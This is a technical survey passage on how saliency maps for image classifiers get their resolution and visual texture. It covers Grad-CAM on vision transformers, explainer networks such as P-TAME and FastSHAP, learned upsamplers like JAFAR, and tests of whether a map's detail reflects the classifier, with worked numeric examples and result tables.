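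To compute a class activation map from a vision transformer, researchers have to arrange the tokens back into a grid, choose a layer, and decide what to do with any tokens that don't represent a patch. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that most papers don't fully describe how they adapted Grad-CAM. Two maps labelled Grad-CAM may therefore come from different calculations. A map from ViT-B/16 has one value per patch token, so its native resolution is 14×14, the same as VGG16's.

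Other transformers merge tokens between layers, which leaves a coarser grid. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) examined Swin-B, PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S, which all end with a 7×7 grid, and found visible square blocks in their class activation maps. Swin restricts attention to shifted local windows, but these aren't the cause, since the other two models don't use shifted windows and showed similar or stronger blocks. The blocks were the same for Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, which used the same grid and bilinear upsampling. They had edges at the cell boundaries, where bilinear interpolation should give gradual slopes. Nearest-neighbour copying at some stage, perhaps in the display, would explain the edges better.

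Attention weights, which show how much each token takes from every other token, can also serve as a saliency map. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) notes that they are often noisy and not necessarily specific to a class. Attention rollout multiplies the weights through successive layers. If one token takes 60% of its content from a second token, which took 50% of its own from a third, then 30% of the first token's content comes from the third along that path. Other methods use gradients to make the weights class-specific. All of these methods give one value per patch unless they add a separate step to recover detail within each patch.

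Gradient maps of a vision transformer have one value per pixel, but the patches can still be visible, as Bacha and George found for ViT-B/16. The network converts every patch into a vector using the same weights. If neighbouring patches receive similar gradients from the later layers, the same 16×16 pattern appears in each, much like the repeating tile that a strided convolution produces. *Does Explainability Transfer?* describes a fine texture aligned with the attention windows in Swin's maps, based on visual impression rather than measurement.

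A map with a low EF can still show such a grid. The patch grid repeats only 14 times across the image, while the finest possible pattern repeats 112 times, so a grid that is obvious to the eye can add little to the average frequency. Mehrpanah and colleagues report an EF of 0.222 for the plain gradient of ViT-B/16 and 0.263 for that of ResNet50, so the transformer's maps have less fine variation by this measure. The benefit of smoother activation functions didn't carry over to transformers. A transformer with ReLUs had an EF of 0.239, and one with GELU, a smooth alternative, had 0.248.

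Wróbel and colleagues developed DAVE to remove both the grid and the finer noise from gradient maps. They write each layer as an operation L(X) applied to its input X. In attention, for example, L(X) contains the weights for mixing the tokens, and these weights depend on the tokens themselves. The layer's derivative is the sum of two parts, L(X) and the effect of changes in L(X). These parts can differ greatly in size. If the operation multiplies a single number x by 1 + 0.1 sin 50x, the multiplier stays between 0.9 and 1.1, but the derivative also contains the term 5x cos 50x, which can be as large as 5 when x is near 1. DAVE drops the second part because it makes the map fluctuate even when the operation barely changes.

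The grid remains after this step, and averaging over noisy copies, as SmoothGrad does, wouldn't remove it. DAVE therefore also averages over slightly moved or rotated copies of the image. If the image moves 5 pixels to the right, the patch borders stay where they are. Shifting the resulting map back 5 pixels returns the object to its original position but puts the patch borders 5 pixels too far left. Averaging many such maps blurs the borders and preserves the evidence that moves with the object.

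The grid that DAVE removes is a real part of how the network responds to pixels. Wróbel and colleagues leave it out because it is much the same for every image, so it does little to explain why the network predicted a particular class.

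## Training a network to draw the map

Explainer networks learn in advance how to draw the map, so they avoid the hundreds of optimisation steps that a fitted mask needs for each image. However, the fine detail in their maps may come from the explainer network instead of the classifier.

### The common scheme

Most methods of this kind train the explainer network by repeating five steps:

1. Run the explainer network on an image to get a small grid of mask values between 0 and 1.
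2. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image and hide the parts where the mask is low.
3. Run the classifier, with its weights frozen, on the masked image.
4. Compute a loss that falls as the class probability rises, and that grows with the mask's area and variation.
5. Carry the derivatives back through the classifier to the explainer network, and adjust only the explainer network.

The loss is usually close to

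−log p + a × area + v × variation

where p is the class probability of the masked image, and a and v are the penalty weights. Fitted masks use much the same terms, but here a single network has to produce good masks for every training image. After training, only the first step and the enlargement remain. The map for a new image is therefore a prediction of which mask would preserve the class, and the method doesn't check that prediction against the classifier.

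The penalty weights affect whether the edges look hard or soft. Here are two masks for a row of eight cells in which the object fills the middle four. Area and squared variation are averages over the eight cells.

| Mask | Values | Area | Squared variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Soft | 0, 0.5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.625 | 0.125 |

Both masks show the whole object, so suppose the classifier gives both masked images the same probability. Then the soft mask has the lower loss if v is larger than a, and the hard mask does if v is smaller.

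The explainer network's design also affects how the map looks. The size of its output grid determines how many separate values the map has. Skip connections, which pass feature maps from early layers directly to later ones, can add outlines and textures. Bilinear enlargement then spreads each edge over at least the width of one grid cell.

### Outlines from a U-Net

Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, trained an early network of this kind. Their loss has an extra term for the part of the image that the mask removes:

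λ₁ TV(M) + λ₂ AV(M) − log f(kept) + λ₃ f(removed)^λ₄

TV(M) is the squared form of total variation for the mask M, and AV(M) is the mask's average value. The other two terms use the class probabilities of the part the mask keeps and the part it removes. With λ₄ at 0.3, as in the ImageNet experiments, a remaining probability of 1% still counts as 0.25 before weighting, so the mask has to cover nearly all the evidence. In one photograph of seals, a very small region showing a single seal was enough for the class "seal", but a much larger region had to be removed to prevent that classification. The last term favours the larger region, which probably helps explain why the finished masks tend to fill whole objects.

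The masks also have sharper outlines than masks fitted to single images. Dabkowski and Gal attribute the blur of fitted masks to the strong variation penalty that keeps out adversarial specks. They trained each explainer network on 250,000 images, too many for it to easily learn a special pattern of specks for each one. They also varied the fill at random, using a blur half the time and a noisy random colour otherwise, so that the network couldn't exploit any one fill.

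The outlines are detailed because the network is a U-Net, which shrinks an image to a coarse grid and then enlarges it again. The shrinking half, a ResNet50, reduces a 224×224 image to a 7×7 grid, where a filter weakens the cells that don't match the requested class. The enlarging half doubles the grid's width and height three times, to 56×56, and each time adds the ResNet50 feature map of the same size through a skip connection. Bilinear interpolation then enlarges the result to 224×224. Because the class filter is applied at 7×7, the finer layers mostly adjust the shape.

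When the network always received the correct class during training, it learned to ignore the class and mask the dominant object. Dabkowski and Gal fixed this by requesting a false class 30% of the time and applying only the area penalty in those cases, so that an empty mask gave the lowest loss.

They trained separate explainer networks for AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet50, but the shrinking half of each was the same frozen ResNet50. The masks for AlexNet covered slightly larger areas. This difference probably comes from the classifier, since the rest of the setup was the same. The masks for GoogLeNet and ResNet50 were very similar, which could mean that the classifiers use similar evidence or that the shared ResNet50 supplied the same outlines.

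Dabkowski and Gal acknowledge that their network may introduce its own biases. On CIFAR-10, they trained one from random initial weights, and its masks still showed recognisable objects. The network therefore doesn't need pretrained features to produce such masks, at least for small images, but those features may still affect the ImageNet masks.

### One Shapley value per cell

An explainer network can also learn to predict Shapley values. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, avoid computing the correct values for the training images, which would take far too long. They draw a random mask s, which keeps some cells and hides the others, and adjust the explainer network to reduce

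(v(s) − v(0) − sum of the kept cells' values)²

Here v(s) is the class probability with only those cells visible, and v(0) is the probability with no cells visible. This is KernelSHAP's regression, but one network learns to solve it for all images.

In the earlier two-dog example, showing either dog raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9, so each dog's value should be close to 0.8. But Shapley values must add up to the total rise, which is also 0.8, so the best compromise is 0.4 each. Jethani and colleagues didn't enforce this total in their image experiments, and without it the two masks that each show one dog would, on their own, give each dog 0.8. The problem should be smaller with 196 cells, because about 9% of the random masks then hide only one cell, which keeps the sum of the values close to the total.

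The loss doesn't penalize variation, but the output is a 14×14 grid in which each value covers a square of 16×16 pixels, and that by itself rules out fine specks. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022) also has 196 units, in its case because they are the transformer's own patches.

The grid only partly explains how FastSHAP's maps look. Jethani and colleagues ran KernelSHAP on the same 14×14 grid, and its maps were noisy and failed to pick out the important regions, while FastSHAP's reliably highlighted the main objects. KernelSHAP has to estimate 196 values for each image from a limited number of masks. FastSHAP learns from masks applied to thousands of images, so sampling errors in one image matter less, and similar images get similar maps.

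FastSHAP's cleaner maps did better than KernelSHAP's on one accuracy test and slightly worse on another. For a fair comparison, both methods can use a surrogate, a copy of the classifier trained to reproduce its output when parts of the image are missing. On Imagenette, Jethani and colleagues removed cells in order of importance and measured the average accuracy, which was 0.51 with FastSHAP's order and 0.61 with KernelSHAP's (lower is better). When they added cells in that order instead, FastSHAP scored 0.79 and KernelSHAP 0.82 (higher is better). After roughly two and a half hours of training, FastSHAP took about 2.4 seconds to process 1,000 images, while KernelSHAP took almost ten hours.

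### Reusing the classifier's own layers

An explainer can learn to combine the classifier's feature maps instead of training a large second network. *Learning Visual Explanations for DCNN-Based Image Classifiers Using an Attention Mechanism* (2022) introduced L-CAM, which adds a small trainable module after the last convolutional layer. This "attention mechanism" turns the feature maps into one map per class and is largely unrelated to attention in a transformer. One version uses the map to mask the image, and the other uses it to reweight the feature maps. The loss contains the usual terms for class probability, average brightness and total variation. Because L-CAM uses only the last layer, its maps are as coarse as an ordinary class activation map.

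*TAME* (Ntrougkas, Gkalelis and Mezaris, 2023) combines feature maps from several layers of a convolutional classifier. *T-TAME* (Ntrougkas, Gkalelis and Mezaris, 2024) extends the method to vision transformers. On a ResNet50, T-TAME uses three layers and produces 28×28 maps.

T-TAME's map for ViT-B/16 has 196 values however many layers it combines, because every layer has the same 196 patch tokens. Combining more layers can change which patches are bright, but it doesn't make the map finer.

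### P-TAME

*P-TAME* (Ntrougkas, Mezaris and Patras, 2025) instead takes the feature maps from a separate auxiliary classifier. It can therefore explain any image classifier, because it needs only that classifier's outputs when explaining it. The auxiliary network is normally a frozen ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. Its last four blocks produce feature maps with grids of 56×56, 28×28, 14×14 and 7×7.

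The attention mechanism has two stages. The first applies a 1×1 convolution to each layer's feature maps separately, which mixes the channels at each location without using neighbouring locations. It then enlarges the results to 56×56 by bilinear interpolation. The second stage stacks all the channels, applies another 1×1 convolution, and uses a sigmoid function to bring each value between 0 and 1. This produces a 56×56 map for each of the 1,000 classes.

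An early layer can sharpen the soft slope from a deep one. Take four neighbouring locations:

| Stage | Values |
|---|---|
| Deep layer, enlarged | −3, −1, 1, 3 |
| Early layer | 0, 0, 2, 0 |
| Sigmoid of the deep layer alone | 0.05, 0.27, 0.73, 0.95 |
| Sigmoid of the sum | 0.05, 0.27, 0.95, 0.95 |

The early layer responds to an edge at the third location, and the map now reaches full brightness there. The mechanism mixes neighbouring locations only by interpolation, so all fine spatial detail has to come from the auxiliary network's feature maps.

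Training follows the common scheme, with the loss

λ₁ (−log p) + λ₂ mean(E^r) + λ₃ (1/n) Σ [(E(j+1, k) − E(j, k))² + (E(j, k+1) − E(j, k))²]

where p is the masked image's probability for the class that the classifier originally predicted, E contains the map values, and n is their number. The two penalties also cover the maps of 63 or so randomly chosen other classes, which discourages the mechanism from highlighting the same object for every class.

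The exponent r can be 0.5, 1 or 2, which gives a half-bright cell an area penalty of 0.71, 0.5 or 0.25 respectively. A fully bright cell always has a penalty of 1. A high exponent therefore penalises broad, half-bright areas only lightly, while a low one favours a few bright cells.

The last term is the squared variation, which favours gradual edges. It applies before the map is enlarged, when neighbouring cells are 4 pixels apart, so an edge with four steps is about 16 pixels wide.

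Ntrougkas and colleagues chose the penalty weights by automatic search rather than by how the maps looked. The search tried 20 combinations and compared how well the resulting maps ranked pixels by importance on 2,000 validation images. The amount of smoothing in a finished map therefore depends partly on which weights scored best in that comparison.

### Native resolution and the auxiliary network

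These are the numbers of values that the methods compute before enlargement:

| Method | ResNet50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 49 | 196 |
| T-TAME | 784 | 196 |
| P-TAME | 3,136 | 3,136 |

On a ResNet50, one Grad-CAM value covers a square 32 pixels wide, compared with 8 pixels for T-TAME and 4 for P-TAME. On ViT-B/16, P-TAME gives 16 values to each patch that the classifier treats as one token. This extra detail may be real, because the classifier receives every pixel in a patch and can respond differently to each. But the grid size comes from P-TAME's ResNet18, and would be 56×56 for any classifier.

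To test the auxiliary network's influence, Ntrougkas and colleagues used several different auxiliary networks to explain the same ResNet50. For this comparison, they enlarged the maps by nearest-neighbour copying so that interpolation wouldn't hide the differences. The last column gives the deepest layer's share of the weights in the final 1×1 convolution.

| Source of features | Values | Look of the maps | Deepest layer |
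|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, 1,000 classes | 3,136 | Finest | 53% |
| ResNet18, ten classes | 3,136 | Noisier | 53% |
| MobileNetV3 | 49 | Much coarser | 67% |
| MnasNet | 49 | Much coarser | 33% |
| The ResNet50 itself (T-TAME) | 784 | Coarser, more focused | 57% |

Ntrougkas and colleagues conclude from each block's share of the total weight that deeper layers contribute more. But the ResNet18 shares can be explained more simply by the number of channels in each block. The four blocks have 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels, so the deepest has 53.3% of the channels, and it has 53.15% of the weight. The earlier blocks' shares of the weight (6.7%, 13.4% and 26.7%) match their shares of the channels just as closely. The average channel therefore has about the same weight in every block.

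The deepest layer accounts for 53% of the weights but supplies a smaller share of the visible detail. Its contribution starts as a 7×7 grid, so on its own it would look about as soft as a Grad-CAM map. Outlines that follow an object closely have to come from the earlier layers.

### Is the detail about the classifier?

Once P-TAME is trained, the classifier being explained only selects which class's map to show. If faint noise changes how a ResNet50 processes a photograph but not its prediction, the map changes only if the noise also affects the ResNet18. P-TAME can show what usually matters to the classifier in images with similar features, but it has no access to how the classifier processed this particular image.

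The maps from the different auxiliary networks in the comparison generally matched on the most and least important parts of each image, which suggests that the broad locations don't depend much on the choice of network. But all of these networks were trained on ImageNet photographs, so they may have detected the same objects. The look of the maps did depend on the auxiliary network. The classifier was the same ResNet50 throughout, so the coarse squares from MobileNetV3 and the noise from the ten-class ResNet18 can't be properties of the classifier.

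In another comparison, however, Ntrougkas and colleagues found differences between classifiers when they used the same kind of ResNet18 to explain VGG16, ResNet50 and ViT-B/16. The maps were similar for a photograph with an easily located object. For another, in which the class had no clear location, the ViT-B/16 map was more detailed and left out an irrelevant number "29", while VGG16's map showed much less detail on an equally fine grid. They suggest that better classifiers support more detailed explanations. That is possible, but the difference appeared in a single photograph, and a different variation penalty for each classifier could have a similar effect.

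They also ran a parameter-randomisation test, which replaces the classifier's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and compares the maps before and after. The similarity between the maps dropped sharply as soon as randomisation began, and they conclude that P-TAME is highly sensitive to the classifier's weights.

The strength of this evidence depends on whether they retrained the attention mechanism for each randomised classifier, which their description leaves out. If they didn't, the random weights could affect the map only by changing the predicted class. The test would then show that P-TAME produces different maps for different classes, which is much weaker evidence. Even with retraining, a drop in overall similarity wouldn't show where the fine outlines come from. A stricter test would keep the class fixed, retrain the mechanism, and compare the outlines separately from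 the broad locations.

### Learned upsampling

A trained network can also replace the final enlargement step of a class activation method. *F-CAM* (2021) argues that interpolation ignores colour and texture, so the map's edges do not match the object's. It trains a decoder to produce a full-size map, using pixels sampled from the bright and dark parts of the coarse map as examples of object and background. This improved localisation on photographs of birds and on OpenImages, a large collection of varied photographs.

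Ntrougkas and colleagues stress in the T-TAME paper that locating an object and explaining a classification are different goals. Their ViT-B/16 map for an image of a Siamese cat is bright mainly on the head. A decoder that learned to outline whole objects might extend the highlight over the body, which would improve localisation but misrepresent what the classifier relied on.

*JAFAR* (Couairon, Chambon and colleagues, 2025) enlarges the feature maps before Grad-CAM combines them. For a transformer such as ViT-B/16, the maps start as a 14×14 grid. JAFAR compares each output pixel with every coarse cell, using the photograph's colours and textures and the transformer's features. A softmax turns the match scores into weights, and the pixel receives the weighted average of the cells' features.

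Suppose four pixels lie between the centre of a dog cell with the value 1 and the centre of a grass cell with the value 0. The first three pixels are brown and the last is green. If a good match scores 3 and a poor one 0, the results are:

| Enlargement | Values |
|---|---|
| Bilinear | 0.875, 0.625, 0.375, 0.125 |
| Matching by appearance | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 |

The second row has a sharp edge where the colour changes. Both rows are just different mixtures of the two original values, so JAFAR adds no new measurement of the classifier.

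JAFAR learns by predicting the features that the same transformer would compute from a larger copy of the image. Those targets have at most 32×32 cells, but the finished upsampler can produce 448×448 grids. The detail beyond 32×32 is therefore extrapolated, without direct supervision during training.

Couairon and colleagues report these results for Grad-CAM:

| Measure | Bilinear | JAFAR |
|---|---|---|
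| Average drop in confidence (lower is better) | 19.0 | 17.4 |
| Images with increased confidence (higher is better) | 18.5 | 30.9 |
| Complexity (lower is better) | 59.9 | 44.1 |
| Combined score (higher is better) | 61.7 | 73.3 |

Most of the large gain in the combined score comes from lower complexity, which here measures the map's overall brightness, rather than from greater faithfulness. The score is the harmonic mean of 100 minus the drop, 100 minus the complexity, and a measure of consistency. If JAFAR's complexity had stayed at 59.9, its combined score would have been only 62.5. Confidence also rises on more images with the sharper maps, which is better evidence that they keep useful parts of the image.

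### How much interpolation already provides

Researchers have tested learned upsamplers more thoroughly on dense prediction, where a model predicts something for every pixel, such as the type of object or the distance from the camera. The figures below are for object types and give the percentage overlap between predicted and labelled regions, averaged over the classes. Cityscapes is a dataset of street scenes, and AnyUp is a later upsampler that works with different networks without retraining.

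| Comparison | Bilinear | JAFAR | AnyUp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wimmer and colleagues, PASCAL VOC | 81.4 | 84.4 | 84.0 |
| Seo and colleagues, PASCAL VOC | 81.3 | 82.1 | 82.2 |
| Horikawa and colleagues, PASCAL VOC | 77.9 | 80.5 | 80.7 |
| Horikawa and colleagues, Cityscapes | 56.8 | 56.6 | 56.8 |

*AnyUp* (Wimmer, Truong and colleagues, 2025) found clear gains over bilinear interpolation. Most of that advantage disappeared in *Upsample Anything* (Seo, Hamilton and Kim, 2025), which trained the final prediction layer for 100 passes through the data instead of the usual 10, though it still found larger benefits for estimating depth and surface orientation. In *AnchorUp* (Horikawa, Toida and colleagues, 2026), which averaged results over seven networks, bilinear interpolation matched JAFAR and AnyUp on Cityscapes but not on PASCAL VOC. Another learned upsampler, NAF, beat bilinear interpolation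 on Cityscapes with a score of 60.6.

Horikawa and colleagues say the differences are small because feature maps are smooth over most of an image, so interpolation already gets most locations about right. Their own upsampler learns only a correction to the bilinear result. This correction was nearly flat inside objects and concentrated on their outlines. It had more power than the bilinear result at frequencies between about 0.06 and 0.3 cycles per pixel, or waves roughly 3 to 17 pixels long. The correction therefore mainly adds detail about the size of a 16-pixel patch or smaller, which has to come from the photograph.

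### Edges borrowed from the photograph

Taking edges from the photograph makes sense in dense prediction because the correct answer usually changes at an object's outline. A classifier's evidence need not follow that outline, since the classifier may rely on a dog's head and ignore the body, or also use the grass next to the dog.

Seo and colleagues' method is the clearest example of a saliency map that takes its edges from the photograph. For each photograph, it learns mixing weights that rebuild the full image from a shrunken copy, then uses those weights to enlarge a feature map. The weights depend only on colour and position, so they would be the same for any two classifiers with the same grid size. As with LIME's superpixels, the classifier determines the values on either side of an edge but not where the edge lies.

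Matching by appearance can also put saliency in the wrong place. Wimmer and colleagues found that JAFAR sometimes uses information from distant, unrelated parts of an image, so they limited AnyUp to nearby cells. In a saliency map, a brown wall could become bright because it resembles a brown dog on the other side of the photograph.

When an explainer network learns from masked images, the edges in its maps are somewhat better evidence of what the classifier uses, because the classifier's response to those edges was part of the training. But the network can achieve a low average loss by generally following object outlines, even if the classifier ignores half of a particular object.

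An easy way to test an edge in a finished map is to blur a narrow strip of the photograph on each side of it, one strip at a time, and rerun the classifier. If blurring the bright side lowers the class score much more than blurring the dark side, the edge reflects the classifier as well as the photograph. If neither strip changes the score, the edge may have come from the photograph alone.

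## Whether a map's look reflects the classifier

Blurring strips of the photograph tests one edge in one map. It is harder to test whether a general trait such as scatter comes from the classifier, because comparisons between methods usually cover different parts of the network. Grad-CAM is normally applied at the last convolutional layer, so it covers only the few steps between that layer and the score, while a pixel gradient covers the whole network. If the Grad-CAM map looks smooth and the gradient map looks scattered, the cause could be the method or the layer.

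### Comparing methods at the same layer

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, separated these two causes. They split the network at a chosen layer, treated everything before it as fixed preprocessing, and explained the rest as if the feature maps were the input image. This lets any method run at any layer; occlusion, for example, covers patches of the feature maps instead of the photograph. They applied each method at the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer, and enlarged the smaller maps by bilinear interpolation. The first version used VGG11 and ResNet18. The extended version, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023), covers seven networks and concentrates on VGG19 and ResNet152.

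The test images are 2×2 grids of photographs, each of which the network classifies with at least 99% confidence when it is shown alone. A map's score is the share of its positive saliency that falls on the photograph of the class being explained. If the four photographs receive 6, 2, 1 and 1 units of positive saliency, and the first shows that class, the score is 0.6. A uniform map scores 0.25.

In the simpler test, the Grid Pointing Game, the network processes the whole grid at once. A map for one breed of dog may then highlight another breed in the opposite corner. That map may be correct, because the second dog can raise the first breed's score. Rao and colleagues therefore designed DiFull, in which each photograph passes through the network separately and has its own classification head. The other three photographs can't affect that head's score, so any saliency on them is wrong. Two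 of the four photographs show the same class, which exposes methods that highlight everything typical of that class.

The results follow the same broad pattern on VGG19 and ResNet152:

| Method | Grid game: input | Grid game: middle | Grid game: final | DiFull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | Poor | Poor | Very good | Nearly perfect |
| Grad-CAM | Poor | Poor | Very good | Worse than in the grid game at the final layer |
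| RISE | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| LRP, best settings | Good | Good | Good | Nearly perfect |

At the input, Integrated Gradients put positive values almost as often outside the correct photograph as inside it. Grad-CAM did no better at the input, and its maps followed edges in all four photographs. At the final layer, the two methods performed about equally well. Much of the usual contrast between a scattered Integrated Gradients map and a soft Grad-CAM map therefore comes from computing them at different layers.

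For ResNets, this agreement follows from the formulas alone. As in the earlier example with ears, fur and grass, the derivative is the same in every cell of a channel, so gradient times input gives the same values as Grad-CAM before negative values are removed. Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline also gives these values, because the score is linear in the activations. VGG19 has more layers after its feature maps, so the agreement there is more informative.

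By contrast, the plain gradient, not multiplied by the activations, is completely even at the final layer of a ResNet. On VGG19 it has a checkerboard-like pattern, which Rao and colleagues attribute to the max-pooling that follows.

DiFull revealed a problem with Grad-CAM's smooth maps. Suppose a row of four cells covers two dogs, and only the first two cells are connected to the score:

| | First dog | Second dog |
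|---|---|---|
| Activation of the ear channel | 4, 0 | 0, 4 |
| Derivative of the score | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| Activation times its own derivative | 2, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Grad-CAM applies the average derivative, 0.25, as the weight everywhere, so the second dog looks as bright on the map as the first even though it can't affect the score. This weakness may matter less in ordinary use, because in an unmodified ResNet the derivatives are the same in every cell and averaging them loses nothing.

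The gradient methods' nearly perfect DiFull scores are also less impressive than they sound, because the derivative of the classifier's output with respect to a disconnected photograph is exactly zero. Rao and colleagues call DiFull a "coarse sanity check" because it doesn't test whether the saliency within the right photograph is correct. RISE's poor scores may be partly due to the use of only 1,000 masks, compared with 4,000 or 8,000 in its original experiments.

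LRP's good scores depend on how it handles negative contributions. A setting called γ gives extra weight to positive contributions as LRP works back through the convolutional layers. The maps located the right photograph well at every layer when γ was high, but poorly when it was 0.01 or lower, especially at the input. Rao and colleagues explain that ignoring negative contributions preserves the signs from the last layers, so the final layer largely determines where the positive saliency falls. An LRP map can therefore look detailed, with a value for every pixel, even though its broad layout comes from a coarse grid.

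### Smoothing Integrated Gradients

Rao and colleagues tested whether scatter at the input is pure noise by applying a Gaussian blur to finished Integrated Gradients maps. If the scatter were only noise, blurring would reveal no signal. The blur's standard deviation was K/4 for a kernel K pixels wide.

On VGG19, input-level maps scored higher in the grid game as the smoothing kernel grew. With a 257-pixel kernel, they scored higher than Grad-CAM at the final layer. The two methods also tended to succeed and fail on the same images after smoothing, which raised the rank correlation between their scores from 0.3 to 0.78.

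The blur works because it lets positive and negative values cancel before the score counts the positive ones. Suppose the values on two photographs are:

- Right photograph: 3, −1, 2, −2
- Wrong photograph: 2, −3, 1, −1

The positive values add up to 5 in the right photograph and 3 in the other, so the right photograph gets 62.5% of the positive saliency. Averaging within each photograph gives 0.5 for the right one and −0.25 for the other, so the right photograph then gets all of the positive saliency. The scattered map did contain the correct location, but only in sums over large areas.

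The areas are very large, though. A 257-pixel kernel turns a single pixel into a blob about 150 pixels wide at half its peak value, and each photograph in the grid is only 224 pixels wide. The grid game tests only whether saliency falls in the right quarter of the image, so it can't show whether the finer variation was also informative. On DiFull, the scores fell slightly because the blur spread saliency across the borders between photographs.

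The benefit also depended on the network. Smoothing helped Integrated Gradients on a ResNet as well, but it didn't reliably help gradient times input there or on a version of VGG19 with batch normalisation. Batch normalisation shifts a channel's activations to centre them on zero. If the average is 6, an activation of 5 becomes −1, and its product with a positive derivative is negative. Rao and colleagues suggest that this makes the signs of these products nearly random and leaves the information about direction in the layer's constant terms, which gradient times input ignores. Integrated Gradients may avoid this problem because its values must add up to the total change in the score.

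### The dispute about scatter

Muzellec and colleagues regard the fine variation in gradients as mostly an artefact. Besides tracing it to max-pooling, they tested whether it helps to predict the classifier's output. For a small change ε to an image x, the gradient predicts

f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + ε · ∇f(x)

They removed more and more of the high frequencies from the gradient, used each filtered version to predict the classifier's output, and compared the prediction with the actual output. The error stayed close to the unfiltered gradient's. It was larger for three controls: a gradient of zero everywhere, the real gradient with its pixels shuffled, and uniform noise. They conclude that the high frequencies are uninformative and can count as noise.

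How far this conclusion extends depends on the changes to the image. Take a gradient of 6, −4, 6, −4, which a strong filter turns into 1, 1, 1, 1:

| Change to the four pixels | Predicted by the full gradient | Predicted by the filtered gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.01, −0.01, 0.01, −0.01 | 0.20 | 0 |

A gradient with its high frequencies filtered out can be used to predict the effect of broad image changes as well as the original gradient can, but it is useless for changes that alternate from pixel to pixel. Adversarial perturbations show that classifiers do respond to fine patterns, so the discarded frequencies can describe real behavior of the classifier. They matter much less to someone who wants to know how the classifier's output changes when a whole ear or wheel disappears.

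Even if max-pooling causes the scatter, the scatter may still reflect the classifier, because the pooling layers are part of it. If a pooled output depends on only one pixel in four, the derivative is correctly zero for the other three.

Mehrpanah and colleagues take the opposite view, that fine variation in the gradient reflects a network's reliance on fine detail. They argue that a method that smooths the gradient in effect explains a different, smoother function, called a surrogate. If g is the surrogate of a classifier f, they define the *explanation gap* as

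G(f, g) = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇g(x)‖² dx

which adds up the squared differences between the two gradients over the data. The plain gradient has a gap of zero because it has no surrogate.

The earlier score with a ripple, sin t + 0.1 sin 50t, shows what the gap means. SmoothGrad with a σ of 0.05 gives almost exactly the derivative of sin t + 0.0044 sin 50t. This surrogate never differs from the original score by more than 0.1, but the derivatives differ by up to 4.8. The surrogate therefore predicts the effect of large changes in t well, but predicts the effect of very small changes poorly. Both camps are right in this example because they use the gradient to answer different questions.

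### Measuring the explanation gap

Most methods never write down their surrogate, so researchers can't compute the gap directly. Mehrpanah and colleagues use the change in Expected Frequency (EF) as a stand-in:

ΔEF = |EF(plain gradient) − EF(map)|

These are their results, multiplied by 10,000. The small convolutional networks classify Imagenette, and the other two networks classify ImageNet.

| Method | Small ReLU network: gap | Small softplus network: gap | ResNet50: EF | ResNet50: gap | ViT-B/16: EF | ViT-B/16: gap |
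|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 0 | 0.263 | 0 | 0.222 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.104 | 0.005 | 0.247 | 0.017 | 0.221 | 0.001 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.253 | 0.010 | 0.221 | 0.001 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.090 | 0.000 | 0.294 | 0.031 | 0.222 | 0.000 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.254 | 0.009 | 0.224 | 0.003 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.097 | 0.025 | 0.133 | 0.130 | 0.181 | 0.041 |
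| LRP | 0.005 | – | 0.282 | 0.019 | – | – |

Grad-CAM has by far the largest gap on both ImageNet networks. On the softplus network, SmoothGrad's gap nearly disappears, which fits Mehrpanah and colleagues' argument that a smoother classifier can give smooth maps without a surrogate.

However, ΔEF compares only how much fine variation two maps contain, not where their bright areas are. The rows 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 have identical spectra, so ΔEF is zero even though they highlight different places. Mehrpanah and colleagues list this insensitivity to position as an advantage, but it means that Integrated Gradients' small gap of 0.010 on ResNet50 doesn't show that its maps resemble the plain gradient's. Guided backpropagation's zero on the softplus network is more meaningful, because without ReLUs its maps should be the same as the plain gradient's.

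The measure also doesn't capture the direction of the change. Guided backpropagation and LRP have more fine variation than the plain gradient on ResNet50, so their gaps can't come from smoothing.

Grad-CAM's large gap is also hard to interpret because its low EF comes largely from bilinear enlargement. In addition, the two methods explain different parts of the network, which is the kind of mismatch that Rao and colleagues set out to remove. Comparing the methods at the same layer would show how much of the gap comes from Grad-CAM's own formula.

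The definition also assumes that the plain gradient is the correct explanation. In the earlier saturation example, a pixel's brightness produced the whole score, but the score's derivative with respect to that pixel was zero. A method that gives this pixel a high value has an explanation gap, although many people would consider its map better than the gradient map. The gap is therefore better understood as distance from the gradient than as a general measure of unfaithfulness.

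### Maps of classifiers with random weights

A parameter-randomisation test, like the one for P-TAME, is a more direct check. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) randomised a network's weights from the output back towards the input. A method that depends on what the network has learned should give a very different map once the weights are random.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed this test. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps still showed crisp outlines of the object when many of the upper layers were random. Clear outlines in a guided backpropagation map are therefore poor evidence that the classifier has learned to use them.

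Multiplying by the image can preserve outlines too. Here is a bright object on a black background with a random gradient:

| | Values |
|---|---|
| Image | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Random gradient | 0.3, −0.8, 0.6, −0.5, 0.9, −0.2 |
| Product | 0, 0, 0.6, −0.5, 0, 0 |
| Absolute value | 0, 0, 0.6, 0.5, 0, 0 |

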